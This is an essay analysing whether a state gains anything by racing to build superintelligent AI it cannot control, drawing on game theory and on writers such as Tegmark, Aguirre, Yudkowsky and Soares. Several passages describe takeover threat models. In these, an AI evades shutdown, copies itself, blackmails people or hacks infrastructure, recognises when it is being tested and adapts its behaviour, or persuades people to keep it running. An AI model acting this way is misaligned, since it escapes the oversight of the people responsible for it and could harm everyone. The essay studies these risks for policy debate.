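# Is It a Strategic Mistake for a State to Build Superhuman AI It Cannot Control?

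## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Since about 2024, strategists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over what a state should do if it could build ASI before its rival but did not know how to control it. In most of these discussions, the state is the United States and the rival is China. A state that built ASI might win a contest that happens only once, but it might also create a system on its own territory that no one controls. The dispute is over whether building ASI under those conditions would be a mistake judged by the state's own goals, leaving aside whether it would be morally right.

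Many writers write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use AGI to mean systems that perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think ASI may follow soon after, because AI that can do AI research could speed up work on its successors.

Loss of control means that the builder can no longer direct, correct or shut down its AI. This can happen without the system being hostile. Rendall and colleagues worry most about an ASI that harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using up resources they need. Experience with older weapons doesn't prepare anyone for this problem. A nuclear missile sits in its silo until somebody launches it, but an ASI's military value would lie largely in its ability to act by itself, as Katzke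 and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*.

The chance that a builder keeps control of the ASI it deploys is the control probability, or π.

### Impossible, uncertain or slow

People who say that states "can't control" ASI may mean any of three things, and the debate often runs them together.

They may mean that control is impossible, so π is zero however much the builder spends. They may mean that control is uncertain, so π is between zero and one. Or they may mean that control is possible but takes time, so a state can raise its π by going slower, though this lets its rival catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds its model on this last assumption. In the model, a state that pauses has a π of 1 but advances more slowly than a state that races, which has a π of 0.85.

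An example from Katzke and Futerman shows that an argument that works in one of these cases can fail badly in another. Suppose the US is on the verge of ASI and gives itself a 90% chance of controlling it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the US holds back. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state whose priority is survival would count Chinese dominance and a loss of control, whoever caused it, as equally bad. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so the US builds.

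If everything else stays the same, holding back becomes the safer choice once π drops below 80%. If π is zero, building makes the worst outcome certain, while holding back leaves an 80% chance of avoiding it. But if the US were sure that China would build, any π above zero would favour building.

The example is crude because it counts no gain from winning and treats the 20% as fixed, although an American project might itself push China into building. Still, it shows how two people can seem to disagree about strategy when they disagree about π. Someone who expects ASI to be uncontrollable and someone who would accept a 10% risk may well be reasoning the same way from different estimates of π.

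### Why ASI is a matter for states

Private companies do most of the work on advanced AI. The main reason for a government to treat ASI as a question of national survival, and not just industrial policy, is that it might give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, an essayist at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

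That is a demanding standard. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, and that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough now.

Katzke and Futerman set out what ASI would have to do to meet the standard. It would have to produce a sudden jump in military capability, because other states could keep pace with a gradual rise, or see what was coming and interfere. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, which today protects even the weaker side in a conflict between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts worry ASI could do this by finding and destroying an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. Whether any of this would work is disputed.

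If artificial superintelligence (ASI) could overpower the armed forces of every great power, a state that cared about survival above all could hardly ignore a rival's ASI project, since losing the race would put it at the rival's mercy. But that same power would make losing control of the system more dangerous, because it could overpower its builder's forces too. The result would be shared ruin (D), a disaster for both the builder and its rivals.

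However, Mateusz observes that an AI might be able to wreck or take over human civilisation and yet be useless for shifting world politics in one country's favour. A government that correctly judges ASI to be enormously powerful could therefore still be wrong to expect to wield that power.

### Three games

Whether racing benefits a state depends on what its rival does, so writers on all sides of the debate have used game theory. In the tables below, states A and B each choose either to race or to hold back. Racing means developing ASI as fast as possible. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are only illustrative.

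Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s, as RAND's newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes. Applied to ASI it looks like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 10. A state in this game makes no mistake by building, or at least none it could correct alone. It can rely little on promises of restraint unless someone can punish cheating. The remark "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," which *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes to dispute it, rests on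 this reasoning.

Suppose, though, that racing alone is no great prize, because the lone racer may well lose control of what it builds or provoke a war on the way. Cut that payoff from 12 to 2 and the result is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Both outcomes are stable, in the sense that neither state gains by switching alone (a Nash equilibrium). So the answer turns on expectations. Building is a mistake if the rival would have held back, and the sensible choice if the rival was going to race regardless. With these payoffs A should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that B will, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could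 be far from perfect and still do their job. That threshold comes entirely from the made-up numbers, of course, and a smaller gain from mutual restraint would raise it. (The payoffs are Katzke and Futerman's own, but they print the two mixed cells the other way round. Anyone who reads their table in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, will find a different game from the one their text describes.)

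The game such a reader will find is the harmony game:

| Harmony game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| A races | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In this case, a state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. Building is therefore clearly a mistake, and the state can see this without a treaty or any trust in its rival.

If π is zero for everybody, and a single uncontrolled ASI is enough to ruin everybody, the situation is close to harmony. Racing never helps, and it does harm whenever the rival would have held back. The game differs slightly from the one in the table because, if the rival races, everybody is ruined whatever A does.

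All three tables treat the two states as equals. Roussel and colleagues give one state a lead and find another possible game, which they call Subversion. In it, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, and the laggard races because it can overtake a cautious leader. In their model, which game the states face depends mostly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning would be, and on the size of the leader's lead. Much of the disagreement over which game states are playing is about those quantities.

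### How the argument developed

Americans talked of an "AI race" before this debate began, but Mateusz notes that for years the phrase could have meant ordinary economic competition. Mateusz dates the rise of the argument for a race to world dominance to 2024. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. It calls controlling AI much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem", but a solvable one. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner urges the United States to win the race, partly because a comfortable lead would leave time to get safety right. That October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The physicist Max Tegmark replied that such a contest would be "not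 an arms race but a suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes.

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to ..." AGI. The Commission only advises Congress, but all 12 of its members, from both parties, voted to approve the report. Its definition of AGI includes systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most other writers would call superintelligence. The report proposed two measures for getting there, neither of which deals with keeping control of the resulting AI: multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX Rating", a defence procurement priority, for the supplies they need.

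An interviewer put that point to one of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, a few months later in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Kuiken conceded that there were risks to confront along the way, but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. The interviewer had asked whether anyone would control ASI, but Kuiken's reply addresses who should control it.

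The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose criticism Mateusz summarises, pointed out that the Commission cited no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, published in December 2024, Katzke and Futerman granted the racers' premises that ASI would be decisive and that states are rational and well informed, but argued that those premises make a race ruinous.

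Strategists began giving the subject serious attention in 2025. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter one another from seeking ASI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such project. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, collected widely differing views. Miles Brundage warned that unrestrained competition invites disaster, Sarah Kreps argued that faster development could stabilize relations between the powers, and James Fearon doubted that ASI would undo nuclear deterrence.

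The formal models that came next disagree. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found that shared ruin, however large, does not affect the choice between leading and following when the rival is certain to build anyway. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and attributes the disagreement to timing, since Abraham and colleagues model states that have yet to start racing, while Tan models states that already are.

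Roussel and colleagues argued in May 2026 that a moratorium can be in a state's self-interest if the state considers losing control bad enough. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (June 2026), Root started with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and found conditions for cooperation only after adding existential risks that accumulate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommended that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster whichever way AGI arrives, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

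### The positions

- A state gains nothing by building ASI it cannot control, because it has created a new power on its territory and no weapon for itself.
- States should hold back by agreement, since each would rather see mutual restraint than a race, provided it can trust the other to comply.
- A state should build first, because its rival will build anyway and even a doubtful chance of control is better than none.
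- ASI probably would not decide the contest between nuclear powers, so a state has less to gain from winning the race, and less to fear from losing it, than the racers suppose.
- Even a system that nobody can control may be worth having as a threat, because rivals would pay to keep its owner from releasing it.

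## The case that the builder gains nothing

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, responded within a day to the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project. In a statement published on 20 November 2024, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, the institute's president traced the recommendation to "the false hope that [AGI] will grant its creator power" (Tegmark, 2024). A month earlier, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark had criticised Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies for the same reason. He thought the plan would probably end with unaligned machines, whose goals don't match human interests, overthrowing the American government and every other human centre of power.

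Tegmark usually writes of AGI, but he expects it to improve itself so quickly that his argument is in practice one about ASI.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the same institute, makes the most general version of this claim. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that the first builder of superintelligence would not possess it for long, if at all, and would "merely determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". A tool gives power to its user, but Aguirre thinks AI will "more and more absorb power" as it grows more intelligent, general and autonomous, because people will hand it decisions or it will take them.

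### The argument in steps

Tegmark, Aguirre and their allies put the case in different ways, but it comes to roughly this:

1. An ASI could outthink and outmanoeuvre any human institution, including its builder's armed forces and intelligence services.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and a state that races will deploy one before anybody finds out. Its π is therefore zero or close to it.
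3. An ASI that nobody controls does not work for its builder, so the builder has acquired no weapon.
4. The system would pursue ends of its own at people's expense, and nobody could take back control afterwards. The builder shares in the ruin.
5. The same goes for an ASI that the rival builds, so the rival has no prize to win and the state has none to deny it.
6. The state therefore does best by not building, whatever the rival does.

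### Why a racing state would lose control

Aguirre defines "meaningful human control" as requiring that people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. These abilities depend on one another. For example, being able to shut the system down is little use to a government that can't tell when it should.

Aguirre gives three reasons to think that nobody could meet these requirements with an ASI. One is that control is adversarial, and people should expect to lose to a system that is faster and more strategic than they are, whatever restraints they start with. Another is the difference in speed, which is a problem even if the system's goals match its makers' exactly. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of the rest of the company. When the executive spends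 what feels like a week on a decision, nearly a year passes for everyone else. Even with a perfectly loyal staff, the executive isn't running the company in any useful sense.

Aguirre's remaining reason is about how people are building AI. Companies and countries are racing, economic pressure pushes them to delegate more and more to AI, and autonomous systems may spread beyond anyone's reach. This reason differs from the other two because a state could escape some of it by refusing to race.

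In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (2025), a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. The company's bylaws might require it to do what the fern wants, but the two differ so much in speed and range of action that the bylaw would have no effect. He extends the analogy to criticize the AI companies' main plan, which is to have each generation of AI help align the next. In this version, the fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up through the school system to the head of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but the company would end up doing what the fern wants only as far as its managers happened to care about ferns.

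Aguirre also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. In his rough version, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom. Taken literally, this would make driving a car impossible. A controller needs only enough responses to keep the relevant outcomes within bounds, and shutting a system down could require considerably fewer responses than directing it in detail.

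For Tegmark the trouble is mainly one of timing. *The Hopium Wars* rests on the judgement that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to align or control it. Most of what companies call alignment, Tegmark says, trains language models not to *say* bad things, which is some way from training them not to *want* bad things. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. A company may reply that it has a plan but must keep it from competitors. Tegmark doesn't believe this, because a company that lost the race would be far better off if the winner could control its AI. The same reasoning applies to states: an American government that had worked out how to control ASI, and feared that China might get there first, would have good reason to send Beijing the instructions. (It's less decisive than Tegmark makes it sound. A company that expects to win may hold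 on to its methods, and so may one whose methods would also help a competitor to build faster.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach the same conclusion by considering how developers train AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their book's argument. Developers train a modern AI with an automated process that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Rewarding an outcome also doesn't produce a desire for that outcome. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness because it led them to energy-rich food, but they then invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste and contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI trained to please people to end up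 with wants similarly removed from human welfare, and to act on them once it has the power to.

### What an uncontrolled ASI would do to its builder

Like Rendall and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an ASI to harm people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, not out of hatred. Similarly, people clear orangutans' forests because they want the land, even though most people wish orangutans well.

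Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an ASI would win but don't claim to know how. As AI Frontiers explains, the book separates "hard calls" about details from "easy calls" about outcomes. For instance, anyone can predict that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat a human opponent without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could begin, for example, by paying people, blackmailing them, or breaking into the computers that run power and water supplies. They note that one language model with an account on X holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, after it asked for money to hire a server and its followers donated. They also think that AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human" could be enough, since it could copy itself at once and work without rest.

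*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that many who share this view also believe that once somebody activates a superintelligence without having solved alignment, nobody will ever be able to regain control of it or change its goals. If they are right, a state couldn't treat its first attempt as a trial run.

If this is how control fails, it makes no difference who built the system. Its goals are an accident of training, and it has no loyalty to its maker or its maker's country. Aguirre argues that if humanity loses control to AI, the US government and the Chinese Communist Party both lose control of their countries.

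The arguments about control don't quite establish that an ASI would be indifferent to its maker. An AI can disobey its maker and still have values its maker gave it. In Aguirre's own example, ChatGPT will refuse to design a poison even for an OpenAI employee, because OpenAI trained it to refuse. An ASI might likewise ignore every order from Washington and yet keep some disposition from its training that favours Americans. So the claim of indifference depends on training failing to instil values, as well as on commanders losing control. The analogy of the slow chief executive doesn't show that training will fail, since the executive's staff may be loyal, but Yudkowsky and Soares do argue that it will.

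"Shared" harm could also mean two things. The harm could be equal for everyone, as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asserts. That requires an ASI that can reach every country, has a use for what it finds there, and moves too fast for distance or warning to help. Or everyone could suffer, but the builder first and most, since an ASI would start out on its builder's computers and networks. Tegmark warns that a country in an AI race would have every incentive to hand decisions over to the AI, which could end up in charge of the systems that keep the United States secure, with nuclear and financial systems almost unprotected against it. The builder would fare worst only if the damage stayed mostly within its borders or spread slowly enough for other countries to cut themselves off.

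Penguin, which publishes the book, advertises ASI as a "global suicide bomb". The phrase combines the claim that ASI would harm its builder most with the claim that it would kill everyone. A writer can't rely on both at once. If everyone is dead within months, it hardly matters that the builder died first. If others survive, the writer has to explain why an ASI that could overwhelm the United States would then stop, or how a weaker country would stop it.

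### The arithmetic

Suppose that π is zero for both states and that the harm is equal for everyone. Let *I* be the cost of building, *D* the shared ruin, and *q* the chance that the rival deploys an ASI if the state abstains. A state that builds pays for the project and then suffers the ruin for certain, so its payoff is −*D* − *I*. A state that abstains suffers the ruin only if its rival deploys, so its payoff is −*qD*. The difference in favour of abstaining is:

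(1 − *q*)*D* + *I*

Neither term can be negative so long as building costs something and ruin is bad. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, the payoffs are:

| Chance the rival deploys (*q*) | Build | Abstain | Advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −101 | 0 | 101 |
| 0.5 | −101 | −50 | 51 |
| 0.9 | −101 | −90 | 11 |
| 1 | −101 | −100 | 1 |

Abstaining is better in every row, including the last, where the rival is sure to build. This is therefore a true harmony game once the cost of building is counted.

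The margin in the last row is tiny, however. The state is ruined whether or not it builds, so not building only saves it money. If building first could prevent the rival's ASI, a π just above 1% would be enough to reverse the choice.

The case for abstaining is stronger if an uncontrolled ASI harms its builder most. Suppose the builder loses 60 and a bystander loses 20. If the rival is certain to build, a state that abstains loses 20, while a state that builds loses 61 even if the rival then gives up. The advantage of abstaining rises from 1 to 41, which gives a state a strong reason to let its rival go first.

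The calculation treats *I* as a pure cost, which is questionable because a country on its way to ASI would also gain better medicine, better software and a larger economy. If those benefits exceeded the costs, *I* would be negative and the result in the last row would reverse. Tegmark answers that a country can get nearly all of those benefits from "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and the AI behind a recent Nobel Prize. If he's right, *I* should count only the extra costs and benefits of going from tools to ASI, and those extra benefits are small.

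The assumption that the rival would also lose control matters less than it seems to. If China kept control of its ASI, an American government that had abstained would face Chinese dominance instead of ruin. Abstaining is still better as long as that government considers dominance no worse than ruin. Building can be better if it would rather see everyone ruined than its rival victorious. Suppose it counts Chinese dominance as a loss of 150 and is sure that China will build ASI and keep control. It then loses 150 by abstaining and 101 by building. One reader who commented on *The Hopium Wars* thought that much of the disagreement came down to whether loss of control is a likelier or graver danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

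### Would each state abstain alone?

Tegmark thinks the United States and China could each hold back "purely out of national self-interest", as they do with unsafe drugs and aircraft. Most other advocates of restraint want a treaty. Under the plan in *The Hopium Wars*, each government would allow any tool AI that met its safety standards but withhold approval from AGI until developers could show in numbers that it was safe. Tegmark models this requirement on the standards for jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001% per year. The rules would cover development as well as deployment, as they do for biological research that could start a pandemic. Once both powers had such rules, they would have reason to harmonise them and to press other countries to adopt them.

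The comparison with drugs works for a state's decision to abstain, but not for what happens if another state builds. An unsafe medicine sold in Shanghai doesn't harm people in Ohio, but an uncontrolled Chinese ASI would ruin Americans however strict American law was, and the −*qD* in the calculation accounts for that harm. Another of Tegmark's readers objected that the only winning move is agreement, and that this is quite different from not playing. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably agree. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2025, described their book's demand as a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research. The two positions are compatible because, if π is zero, a state does best by abstaining whatever others do, but it still badly wants them to abstain too.

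That companies and countries are racing to build AI doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, thinks people confuse what the players are doing with what would benefit them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) gives the example of chess champions who play ferociously at a tournament, which is a mistake if all the prizes are for checkers. Grace thinks going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

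Grace makes a more modest claim than Aguirre. She argues that rushing to build advanced AI can be the losing move, but leaves open how often it is. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an essay in TIME (2023), she writes that a party to an ordinary arms race can hope to get ahead and win, whereas with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that otherwise someone else might, and less carefully. Grace says that whether sprinting is a mistake depends on how much safety a slower pace buys, how far one party's precautions protect the others, how bad it is to come second, and how the others respond.

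An earlier essay, Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), describes two ways to respond to the fear that somebody will build a machine that seizes the world and destroys humanity. One is to first build a machine that seizes the world without destroying humanity. The other is to stop anyone from building such machines. If π is zero, the first isn't available, and a state that attempts it builds the destructive machine itself.

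In a note to *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre gives a precedent for rivals coming to see a race as suicidal. Near the end of the Cold War, he writes, the Americans and the Soviets realised that nuclear winter, the global cooling after a large nuclear war, would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker. Large arms reductions followed. This is decent evidence that a state can be deterred by what its own weapon would do to it. It's weaker evidence for abstaining alone, because both countries kept thousands of warheads and negotiated the major cuts together.

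### The premise that carries the weight

Nearly everything here depends on π being zero or very close to it, but most of the people who make the case claim something narrower. Aguirre allows that a route to controlled superintelligence "might theoretically exist" if developers use formally verified systems (whose properties engineers can prove mathematically) and expand them slowly and with extreme care. He thinks this would require reversing almost all current priorities. Elsewhere he says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. Tegmark says a solution is highly unlikely to arrive in time. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what happens by default under current training methods. They all believe that π is close to zero for a state that races with anything like today's methods.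 Most of their arguments don't rule out that a state that took decades might have a much higher π.

Many AI researchers are less pessimistic even about the default. Grace reports in TIME that nearly half of the more than 550 researchers she surveyed in 2022 saw at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. That is an alarming risk, but it is far from near-certainty.

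The other premise is that losing control leads to ruin. The argument doesn't need this premise if π is exactly zero, because a state that spends a fortune on a machine it can't control has wasted its money even if the machine does no harm. If π is small but above zero, the premise is essential, since a small chance of dominating the world might otherwise be worth taking. According to a Lawfare review of the book, the premise is unproven, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives.

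In the *Executive summary* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre writes that a superhuman AI might or might not treat people well, but that the future would belong to it either way. Tegmark mentions a small "replacement" school, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that would welcome smarter machines taking over from humanity as a worthy next stage of evolution. Governments are unlikely to agree, because a government that no longer governs has lost what it most wanted to protect, even if its former citizens are comfortable. A state's *D* can therefore be very large without anyone dying. But a government that thinks this way will probably regard domination by a rival as the same kind of loss, and it will want to know which is more likely.

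## Comparing uncontrolled AI to a rival power's agents

Several writers argue that a state shouldn't build an ASI it can't control, for the same reason it wouldn't give a rival's agents access to its power stations, banks and military computers just because they were good at their jobs. Versions of this comparison differ on whom the agents work for.

The best-known comparison is Dario Amodei's. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the details: 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that Amodei thinks such a country may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Amodei runs a company that is trying to build such AI, and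 he uses the image to get officials' attention, not to argue against building it.

At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned of millions of "AI immigrants" that travel at the speed of light, need no visas, and are likely to be loyal to a company or government across the ocean, most probably in China or the United States (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). Countries that import AI face this problem because somebody else controls the system. An American government that built its own ASI wouldn't face it.

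A story Harari told later in the session better fits a state that builds its own AI. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, was losing to the Picts and the Scots, so he hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it for themselves. (Harari admits that this is part myth.) Harari said that leaders understand that a human mercenary may rebel, but when they think of using AI to fight their wars, they don't consider that the AI could take power from them.

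Another comparison is with Hernán Cortés, who overthrew the Aztec Empire with a few hundred Spaniards and many local allies who hated the Aztecs. His conquest shows how a small force can beat a large state. But the Aztecs did not create the force that defeated them, as a state that lost to its own AI would have, and Cortés had a king in Spain who profited from the conquest.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that superintelligent AI could be a threat without any foreign power behind it. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, he observes that a nuclear weapon can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. Superintelligent systems could do all three, which would make them "threat actors in and of themselves".

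The comparison is meant to show that capability without loyalty is a liability. A state wants a loyal engineer to be as capable as possible, but it would prefer an enemy spy to be incompetent. An uncontrolled ASI would be like an extremely capable spy, so the abilities that make ASI attractive to those racing to build it would be reasons not to build it. Carlsmith (2022) makes a similar point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, arguing that chimpanzees should be careful about building humans if given the choice.

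### States that let the strangers in

Some states have accepted such guests. Vortigern is said to have done so, though he may not have existed. In 1644 the Ming general Wu Sangui let the Manchus through a pass in the Great Wall so that they would help him fight the rebels who had captured Beijing. The Manchus drove out the rebels and then ruled China until 1912. In both cases an enemy was already winning, which is roughly how people who want to race to ASI see their own situation.

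Employing a former enemy's people sometimes works, though the disasters are better remembered. After 1945 the United States brought over Wernher von Braun and other German rocket engineers, who had just been building missiles for Hitler. They later helped to put Americans on the Moon. The US Army had little reason to trust them when they arrived, but it could take the risk because it could watch them, choose what they worked on and send them home.

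The AI companies are a less reassuring example. Introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, Luisa Rodriguez reports that security experts at the major companies tell him Chinese spies have probably penetrated the companies already and could take whatever they wanted. The companies don't try very hard to prevent this, because the measures that might work would slow them down in the race. So organisations do tolerate a rival's human agents when keeping them out would take too much time.

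Capability without loyalty is therefore a liability only when the host can't limit what the guests do or get rid of them. This makes the comparison depend on the argument about control much more than it first appears to. Someone who thinks π is 0.9 will compare the AI to von Braun, while someone who thinks it is zero will compare it to the Anglo-Saxons.

### Screening, watching and expelling

A state has some advantages with an AI that it lacks with a foreigner. Other people and places have already shaped an immigrant's character, but Carlsmith notes that humans will control many aspects of how they build new agents and how much power they give them. Developers can also repeat a test on the same system thousands of times, which is impossible with a suspected spy.

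The suspect may know that it's a test. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often tell when somebody is testing them, and sometimes adapt their behaviour. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests that developers face the same problem as people dealing with a high-functioning psychopath, who knows what counts as right and can act accordingly when it's useful, but doesn't care. An investigator can check a human suspect's history by talking to old colleagues and looking for bad debts or suspicious trips abroad, but a newly trained AI has no such history.

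Expulsion may be even harder. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects especially savvy AI agents to embed themselves in power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives, making it disruptive to switch them off. An ASI might also spread copies of itself through the internet or, as Rendall and colleagues point out, persuade people to leave it running.

The host does have one large advantage, at least early on. Amodei's geniuses run in a data centre on electricity that somebody else supplies, so the host could disable them by cutting the power. They also need people to do physical work for them until there are enough capable robots. How long this advantage lasts depends on how many buildings the system runs in. In a short story that Jack Clark of Anthropic published with *Import AI 435* (2025), saboteurs blow up a data centre but set an AI project back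 by only a couple of weeks, because software moves the work elsewhere. The story is fiction, but it illustrates why a state that gave an ASI access to everything would give up its best means of expelling it.

### How many there are, and how fast they change

Fifty million is roughly the population of South Korea. A host could face far more AIs than that, since AIs that can copy themselves might come to outnumber humans. Copies of a single system might also have much less to disagree about than fifty million foreigners, who would quarrel, fall in love with the locals and sell one another's secrets. Counterintelligence services depend on this, so the host could find it hard to recruit an informer among the copies.

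The AI geniuses could also improve after they arrive, which armies rarely do to the same degree. Amodei returned to the image of a country of geniuses in a June 2026 essay, complaining that legislation moves too slowly by comparison. While Congress is still working on a law, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the whole country of geniuses. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the critic Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's January essay implicitly assumes that progress mostly stops at that point. If progress continues, a government that has worked out how to live with the geniuses will soon have to deal with something well beyond them.

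One commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology* argues that AI somewhat smarter than people would recognise the danger of building AI much smarter than itself. It would then ban further self-improvement until it had solved its own alignment problem, while still overtaking humanity in every strategic ability that didn't carry this risk.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents a formal version of this idea. In its model, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can switch on a second AI devoted to accumulating power. The first AI leaves the second off because the second would put all its resources into gaining more power and return none of them. Under the model's assumptions, the same holds for any agent facing this choice, however powerful it is to begin with.

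A government is also such an agent, so the model supports the claim that a state wouldn't knowingly admit guests who would take everything. It is less useful to a government that has misjudged its guests, as Vortigern did.

### Threats and bargains

Besides keeping foreign agents out, states imprison, exchange and bribe them, and threaten the governments that sent them. These other measures all require knowing what the other side wants or fears, and a state may not know that about an ASI whose goals arose by accident during training.

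Even if it does know, the two sides might fail to reach a deal because of the timing. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a hostile system would come before it reached superintelligence. People would fear that the AI was about to become stronger than them, and the AI would expect them to try to shut it down. Each might therefore have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Once the AI was clearly stronger, the humans would have little left to threaten it with and would have to rely on its willingness to keep its promises.

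### Nobody sent them

The biggest difference between the two cases is that a rival's spy acquires things for another country. A spy who steals the design of a jet engine gives that country a jet engine, but if an uncontrolled ASI takes over the United States, no other country gains control of it.

An uncontrolled AI doesn't act for a rival state, so its host has no foreign capital to retaliate against and nobody to sign a peace treaty with. But the rival also has reason to help. An American president who found Chinese agents in the power grid wouldn't ask Beijing for help, but one who had lost control of an ASI might well do so. Browne, in the RUSI commentary, argues that no state has an interest in *anyone* developing a technology that would strip all states of their sovereignty, and sees this as perhaps governments' surest basis for cooperation.

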